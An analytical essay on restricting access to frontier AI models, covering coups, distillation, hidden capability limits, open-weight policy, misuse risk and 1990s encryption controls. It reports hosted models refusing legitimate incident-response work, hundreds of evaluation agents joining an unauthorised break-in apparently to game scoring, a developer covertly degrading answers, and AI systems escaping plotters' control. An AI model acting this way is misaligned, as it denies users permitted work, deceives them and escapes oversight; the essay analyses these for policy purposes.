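*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that exclusive access could help a small group seize political power, even in an established democracy. People who try to take power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the state running, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for their cooperation. A group with sole control of the strongest systems could also use them to plan, develop weapons and break into the networks of opponents, who would have no comparable systems to defend themselves with.

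The paper also describes the risks of AI workforces that obey only the head of an institution, and of models that someone has secretly trained to serve them. Access restrictions mostly affect the risk of exclusive control, because they can extend how long only a few people have the best model.

The argument depends on a large gap between that group and everyone else. If several companies and governments have models of similar strength, plotters can't assume their opponents will be helpless. Much also depends on how many military and government jobs humans still do, because human soldiers can refuse an illegal order even if the person giving it has an excellent AI adviser.

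Opening access would not remove the danger either. A developer always has its own model before anyone else does, whatever the rules on outside customers. Publishing the weights would reduce its advantage but also give the model to other groups that might want to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors instead recommend sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, with rules and monitoring for the people who use them.

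The plotters might also lose control. They would have to trust AI systems with tasks they could not supervise, and a system with its own aims might take advantage of that. This makes a successful human coup less likely, but losing control to an AI system would also be dangerous.

The argument is untested because no past coup relied on AI in this way, so I would not treat it as evidence that today's restrictions concentrate political power. It is still a reason to find out who inside a company can use an unreleased model without limits, and whether anyone else can see what they do with it.

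### Learning from a rival's model

If the leader can stop others from distilling its models, followers must do more of the expensive training themselves. The leader can still distil its own models into cheaper ones, so its advantage lasts longer.

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using its services to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services". According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), the clause is broad enough to cover training any machine-learning model.

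In an April 2026 memo, the White House also accused foreign companies of exploiting American models and promised a crackdown (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July, White House officials said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's most powerful model (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*).

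Developers have a reasonable argument for some protection against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If rivals can cheaply copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, fewer companies may pay to develop one, and the market could become more concentrated. But a ban on distillation would mainly hold back American startups and universities if only law-abiding companies obeyed it. If followers stayed just as close to a leader after losing access to its outputs, we could conclude that distillation had not mattered much to competition.

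### Fable's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it also restricted help with building rival models. The original system card said that Fable would be less effective at helping with frontier AI development, such as setting up the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. For cybersecurity and biology, a filter openly passed the request to an older model. For AI development, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken its help without telling the user. It could alter the request, adjust Fable's internal activity or lightly retrain the model.

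Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Its launch announcement listed the other filters but not this one.

Researchers were angry about both the restriction and the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits and hesitated to use the model at all.

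Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces this explanation and adds that dropping the restriction altogether would have been better. Anthropic kept the restriction, but the filter now openly passes these requests to the older model, Opus 4.8, or blocks them and gives a reason.

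Anthropic's stated reason is that Fable might speed up developers whose models pose similar risks but lack similar safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but acting on it also protects the company from competition. The filter reacts to the subject of a request, so it treats careful and careless rivals the same. Safety would be more believable as the main motive if rivals with good safeguards could qualify for full access. Anthropic was already planning a similar programme for biologists.

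The limits probably had little effect on the market. Rivals could use other companies' models, and Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model until that week. But the episode shows that a company can make a model worse for chosen purposes in a way that its users may be unable to detect. Users found out about these limits because Anthropic disclosed them in a 319-page document.

### Officials with wide discretion

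When officials can grant or refuse access without published criteria, companies benefit from being on good terms with them. Companies may hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns or keep quiet about policies they dislike. Officials can reward supporters or punish critics and cite security as the reason, which outsiders will find hard to disprove. A large company can afford more lobbying than a small one, but officials are also more tempted to target it.

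Retaliation is a realistic concern. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department's supply-chain label on Anthropic, finding that the company was likely to succeed in its claim that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech.

The evidence that money buys favours is weaker. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The White House still asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which delayed its general release by 13 days. Anthropic's models, by comparison, were under export controls for 18 days. Nobody outside the government knows whether the gift made OpenAI's review easier.

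Two cases are too few to confirm or rule out the suspicion. It would weaken if similar models were treated similarly over several years, regardless of who had donated or complained. Outsiders would need to see the criteria and the reasons for each decision to check this.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best American models in several areas. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) reported that the administration might ban cutting-edge Chinese models, and that a ban could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic".

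Officials had been considering such measures since 2025. According to The Decoder, the options included putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list and making American companies liable for Chinese models they hosted. Even without a formal ban, either could have made the models too risky to use.

American companies were turning to Chinese models because they were cheap and nearly as good. If those models disappeared, some customers would presumably switch to American open-weight models, which were weaker at the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 47.7 and Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, at 53.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Other customers would pay for closed models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would gain. They would gain less if the lost competition encouraged someone to build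 a better American open-weight model.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it with a longer list of signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The letter claims that open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, and that this competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It also describes a small number of closed models as a security weakness, because a failure in one would affect everyone who relied on it. It offers no measurements for either claim.

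Anthropic did not sign the letter. Some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

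Amodei supports three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- acting against large-scale distillation
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He openly wants this because he fears that authoritarian governments will gain military superiority. By his account, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Mandatory testing would add a fixed cost for every developer it covered, including Anthropic, though he welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models from startups and universities. So although he opposes a ban, his preferred policies could still favour incumbents, depending on how the tests worked and what they cost.

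Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and some of its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to rely less on it. Server makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run models themselves. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome price pressure from Chinese competitors. Meta and Mistral publish the weights of their own models, so they had reason to fear that restrictions on Chinese models might spread to theirs.

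OpenAI's position is harder to explain. It sells closed models and would have gained customers from a ban, but it also has an open-weight model, and Forlini suggests that it may have feared more government control over which models companies can offer. Before OpenAI signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It also reported that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies.

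Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Amodei's statement went against that interest, although he made it under public pressure and after much of the industry had already opposed a ban.

The administration changed course after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. In this case, lobbying by some of the world's largest technology companies helped keep Chinese competitors in the market.

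## How much does wider access add to the risk of misuse?

Criminals and foreign spies can also download, for free, the Chinese open-weight models that American businesses kept access to in July 2026. The added risk depends on what attackers could do without these models, and they already have search engines, hacking software, older models and ways of getting into closed ones. Anyone who wants to keep a model's weights private should be able to say what publishing them would add to attackers' abilities.

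### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that refusal training is often easy to reverse. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks in 2026, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

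*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once one person has removed a model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy. Three of the paper's contributors work for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. The paper adds that a developer can't see where people run a published model, so the developer may never learn of the misuse. If the developer later fixes a fault, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for ordinary work.

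The gap between published and hosted models is narrower than this suggests. Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the added risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters within days, and illegal resellers sell access to closed models. Estimates of the added risk should therefore compare a published model with a hosted model whose safeguards work some of the time.

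A developer cannot take back published weights, which matters most when it has misjudged its model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that discovers a dangerous ability only after publishing the weights can do little more than warn people.

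### Calculating the added harm

In its simplest form, the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do, is

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks in a year, *p₀* is the share that succeed with the tools attackers already have, *p₁* is the share that succeed once they also have the new model, and *H* is the average harm from a successful attack.

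Here is an invented example. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Without the new model 2 percent of attempts succeed, and with it 2.5 percent do. The marginal risk is

1,000 × (0.025 − 0.02) × $1 million = $5 million a year.

This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that makes attacks cheaper will probably increase it. If attempts double to 2,000, there will be 50 successes instead of the original 20, and the added harm rises to $30 million, $25 million of which comes from the extra attempts. A model can therefore add a lot of harm without making any single attack much more likely to work.

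Biological attacks would have very different numbers. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that someone tries to start a pandemic once every ten years, that a success would kill a million people, and that a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. The expected toll is

0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

Nobody knows the real values of *N* or *H* for such an attack, and a tenfold change in either changes the answer tenfold. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree widely about its marginal risk.

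### How small increments add up

Developers tend to compare a new model with those already available. Suppose that every new open-weight release raises the success rate of the invented criminals, who make 1,000 attempts a year, by half a percentage point.

| Releases so far | Success rate | Yearly harm added by the latest release | Yearly harm added by all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | none | none |
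| 1 | 2.5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 3.0% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 4.0% | $5 million | $20 million |
| 8 | 6.0% | $5 million | $40 million |

Each of the eight developers can truthfully say that its model added only $5 million a year, but together the models have tripled the success rate.

The two comparisons suit different decisions. A single developer deciding whether to publish should ask what its own decision would change. If a competitor will publish an equally strong model next month, holding back saves one month's share of the $5 million, or about $400,000. A government considering a rule for all developers should look at the last column, because its rule could affect all eight releases. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

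### Cyberattacks that have already happened

The best-documented attacks involve closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also says that suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

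Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do. No company can monitor downloaded models in the same way. A count of known cases will therefore understate the misuse of open-weight models, and it's hard to say by how much.

Some official evidence now connects open models to real attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, originally written for security testing, let a model plan and carry out an attack. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and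 the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

This is evidence of real harm, but we can't tell from it how much of the harm depends on open weights. The NCSC did not publish a count of attacks or separate those that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably turn to the resellers.

The agency also said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the AI agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker would lack. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. This fits the case in which attempts multiply while each attacker's abilities stay much the same. It also means ordinary precautions still work, and the NCSC thinks they could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

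Only three weeks earlier, however, on 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in their exploitation. The two statements may both be right. Attacks could have risen since September by less than the number of known flaws, or reports from victims could have arrived late. Either way, a trend this recent is a weak basis for predicting next year's attacks.

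The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides little evidence about the marginal risk of wider access, because no outsider was misusing a published model. OpenAI's own models broke in during a security evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in does show that AI agents can attack a real company's network.

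### What models can do in cyber tests

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they had to do so without human help.

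AISI tested two recent OpenAI models and an older one, all closed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
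| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate could be only about 80 percent, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier networks.

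AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what an attacker with the weights could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. This makes them relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human or AI defender responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. On the other hand, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would raise a human attacker's success rate, so marginal risk can't be calculated from this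 test alone.

The best open-weight model that the British and American institutes tested in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was well behind the strongest closed models (CAISI, 2026). In one of the joint tests, carried out around the time of Kimi K3's release, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

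Another test used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

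Tests by the security firm Irregular had similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but produced no verified solutions to the firm's hardest problems.

By summer 2026, an attacker could download a model that would sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Publishing a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably add much more to the risk of misuse, because attackers could use it to take over well-defended networks too. This is an inference from the tests, since nobody has published a model that strong.

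Price affects how many attacks people attempt. AISI calculated in July that a long attack run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack, so these costs are not for equal results. But on shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents.

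Testing a model on its own can also underestimate what it can do. Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, software that directs a model's work and connects it to tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). This makes it a bigger problem that developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them. The weights may look harmless at release and become more dangerous a year later, after someone writes better software to run them with.

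### Biology

For biology, we have trials and tests but no comparable record of attacks. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models of any kind, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The main question is whether AI could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous pathogen.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices could use either AI models or only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together model the workflow of reverse genetics, a technique researchers use to build and study viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the internet group, so the trial found no benefit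 from AI on its main measure.

The study does not rule out an effect from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly hindered participants or helped them a lot. Almost nobody in either group completed the workflow, which makes any difference there hard to detect. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier.

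AI made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For example, if the internet group had answered 10 percent correctly, the AI group would have answered about 42 percent correctly.

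Together, the trials suggest that AI gives novices knowledge much faster than it gives them laboratory skill. A person following good instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. It is unclear how long this obstacle will last, because a stronger model might recognise more of these mistakes and explain how to fix them.

Both trials compared AI with the internet. To measure the risk that publishing weights adds, a trial would also need to compare novices using a hosted model with safeguards to novices using an open-weight model without them. The difference between those two groups might be small if the hosted model's safeguards were easy to get around.

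Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do by tampering with them. According to Zhang's paper on threat actors, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and published the weights.

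That decision is easy to defend when the comparison is with the open models of the time. But a series of such decisions can bring open models close to expert level without any one developer making a large change.

Several other companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. But the companies responded by adding safeguards to their hosted services, and most of those safeguards would stop working if the model weights were published.

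Estimating deaths from test scores requires several more assumptions. Someone must want to carry out an attack, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory, and release a pathogen that spreads. AI may help with some of these steps and hardly at all with others. No trial has measured the whole sequence, so estimates of catastrophic biological risk rest mostly on inference. Even a small probability could justify strict precautions because the potential harm is so large.

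### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The calculation so far counts only what attackers gain, but defenders can use the same models, which lowers the share of attacks that succeed. In the invented example, suppose attackers' use of a new model raises their success rate by 0.5 percentage points and defenders' use of it lowers the rate by 0.8 points. The rate would then fall from 2 to 1.7 percent, and the release would prevent $3 million of harm a year.

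The companies that signed July's letter on open weights argue that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Independent researchers can examine an open model closely, and a security team can adapt it and run it on its own computers. Tse and colleagues add that with open models, defenders depend less on a few closed providers and can respond to attacks faster.

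Evidence from software security gives this argument some support. In November the head of the NCSC said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. A fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker usually has to break into each target separately.

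But these numbers are evidence that AI helps defenders, not that open weights do. Anthropic gave selected software makers access to Mythos for this kind of work without publishing the weights. Nobody has separated the fixes that depended on open models from the rest. Fixes also don't protect a hospital until it installs them, which may take a year.

Another NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more, at least for now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely. Systems that defend a network on their own are not yet reliable enough. An attacker whose AI agent fails can run it again, but a defender's agent might mistakenly shut down the network it was supposed to protect. Zhang's paper also cites early polling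 in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to benefit more in the short term.

Amodei used biology to illustrate his doubts about the letter's claim. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone.

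Amodei's argument depends on a capability that the laboratory trial did not find in models from mid-2025. He wants testing before release to settle the question, and he says the testing would have to be global to be effective. Still, the difference in speed between attack and defence doesn't depend on AI and is a good reason to treat biology more cautiously than software. The evidence that defenders benefit comes almost entirely from cybersecurity, so it can't justify publishing a model that poses a biological danger.

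### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the most detailed public example of an open-weight model helping a defender. The attackers' agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of the company's servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened.

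The team first tried closed models from commercial providers. The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Fortune later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed on the company's systems.

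A security practitioner named Krell also told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. David Sacks wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was arguing against restrictions on open models at the time, and his account doesn't show whether the models would also have refused a vetted user.

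Hugging Face also has an interest here, since its business depends on people sharing models, but it drew a narrow conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2, the model that helped, was months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests but still good enough to analyse the attack. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit of open weights from models that add little to what attackers can already do. A vetted-access scheme could solve the problem of refusals if it approved companies like Hugging Face before they needed help, but those companies would still have to send the evidence of a break-in, including stolen credentials, to another company's servers.

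## What did the encryption export controls of the 1990s do?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Shops can use it to protect customers' card numbers, and enemy armies to hide their orders from American eavesdroppers. In the 1990s Americans could use any encryption within the country, but the US government restricted which encryption products companies could sell abroad.

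### What the controls withheld, and from whom

When the United States set up its Cold War export controls, armies were almost the only buyers of encryption, so the government listed it as a munition. Encryption stayed on the list long after banks and computer companies began to depend on it, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). Whitfield Diffie had helped invent the kind of encryption that secures internet shopping. He and Susan Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports.

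A company that wanted to export a munition needed a licence from the State Department, which had to approve both the product and the customer. Companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who their final customers were. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, judged whether a sale would harm national security. Approval could take months, longer than many buyers would wait.

The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress ordered. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances and several had worked in government, so many critics expected the committee to defend the controls. It found that State Department officials could take as long as they liked to decide on a licence, refuse it without giving a reason, and ignore whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent product. A refused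 company could not appeal.

The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods were much easier than the State Department's. Officials had 120 days to decide, had to consider foreign availability, and might have to defend their decision before a judge. Companies therefore tried to get their products moved from State's list to Commerce's. The government gradually allowed more exports.

| Date | What companies could newly export |
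|---|---|
| 1992 | mass-market software with 40-bit keys, on easier terms |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products, for two years, if the maker planned to add "key recovery" |
| May 1997 | banking software with keys of any length |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without such a plan, and stronger ones for favoured customers |
| January 2000 | retail products with keys of any length, after one review |

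At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, as industry had wanted, but he kept much of the old system. Diffie and Landau report that the staff who handled encryption moved too. Clinton's order also said that the usual rules on foreign availability would not apply, and that courts could not review the question because the evidence might be secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that the order gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports. FindLaw's legal commentary *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* argued that the new review process in effect gave the FBI and the NSA a veto.

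Key recovery lets someone other than the user obtain the key, so that police with a court order can read the data. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and let federal agencies hold copies, but few people wanted it. The 1996 policy left key recovery to private companies and offered export permission as the incentive. It failed too, and in September 1998 the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising to add key recovery.

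### What a longer key does

The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. A key of *k* bits is a string of *k* ones and zeros, so there are

2ᵏ possible keys

and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit one, and trying every 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The National Research Council reports that the machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every possible key. At the same speed, the machine would take the following times on longer keys.

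| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys, and can divide the work among many machines. A thousand of these computers could try every 56-bit key in under three years, but no realistic number of them could try every 128-bit key in that time.

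The committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Encryption at that length was far too weak for a company's trade secrets or personnel records. But Diffie and Landau point out that even 40-bit encryption would have troubled the NSA if many people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, so it can't spend days breaking each one first.

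The US government's standard for unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had used 56-bit keys since 1977. IBM's original design had 128-bit keys, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), and the NSA had a part in the changes. Until 1997, American companies could generally export DES only to banks and a few other favoured customers, even though the government had recommended it to businesses for 20 years.

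### Who was exempted?

The 1992 terms came from a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Mass-market products with 40-bit keys would move quickly to Commerce's less restrictive list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher. Both ciphers were RSA's trade secrets, so a software maker that wanted the quick route had to license one from RSA.

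The rule clearly sent customers to one supplier, RSA, but the company's advantage had limits. Officials usually also approved 40-bit products that used other ciphers, after reviewing each one. Both of RSA's ciphers had also appeared on the internet by 1996. The National Research Council calls the deal an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, which suggests that other software companies wanted it too. No published figures show how much RSA earned from the deal.

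Banks had the best terms. Companies could export encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking or money transactions. Officials also normally let banks, insurers and stockbrokers, American or foreign, use strong encryption for internal communications. The committee thought this made sense, because the world's financial system needed protection and banks had been the main customers for encryption when the exemption began. In *Encryption*, its 1997 report on that year's controls, Commerce said it did not require key recovery for certain financial products because banks had legal duties to keep records and had reliably given investigators access to them.

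Officials normally licensed strong encryption for American companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries, but this practice was not written into the regulations, and sellers could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified. One multinational found it hard to get a licence for strong encryption at its customer-support offices in China because a Chinese company owned the site. During a break-in there, Chinese nationals apparently copied the multinational's computer files.

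The exemptions grew from year to year. In July 1998 Commerce announced terms that covered almost 70 percent of the world's financial institutions, including the 100 largest banks, according to its report on that year, also called *Encryption*. By the end of December the exemptions also covered health organisations, insurers and online merchants. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes another exemption for "recoverable" products, such as the routers and firewalls that direct and guard traffic on company networks. A company's own administrator could retrieve the readable data from these products, so no outside party had to hold the keys.

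By autumn 1997, 40 companies, including some of the country's largest software and hardware makers, had submitted plans to build key-recovery products under the exemption. Commerce had approved 32 and rejected none. In return for a plan, a company could export 56-bit products, while competitors without one could export only 40-bit products. Commerce didn't report how many of the 40 were small, or whether small firms had tried to take part. Some companies had told Commerce that nobody wanted to buy key-recovery features, so a company submitting a plan had to be able to afford to commit to a product that might never sell.

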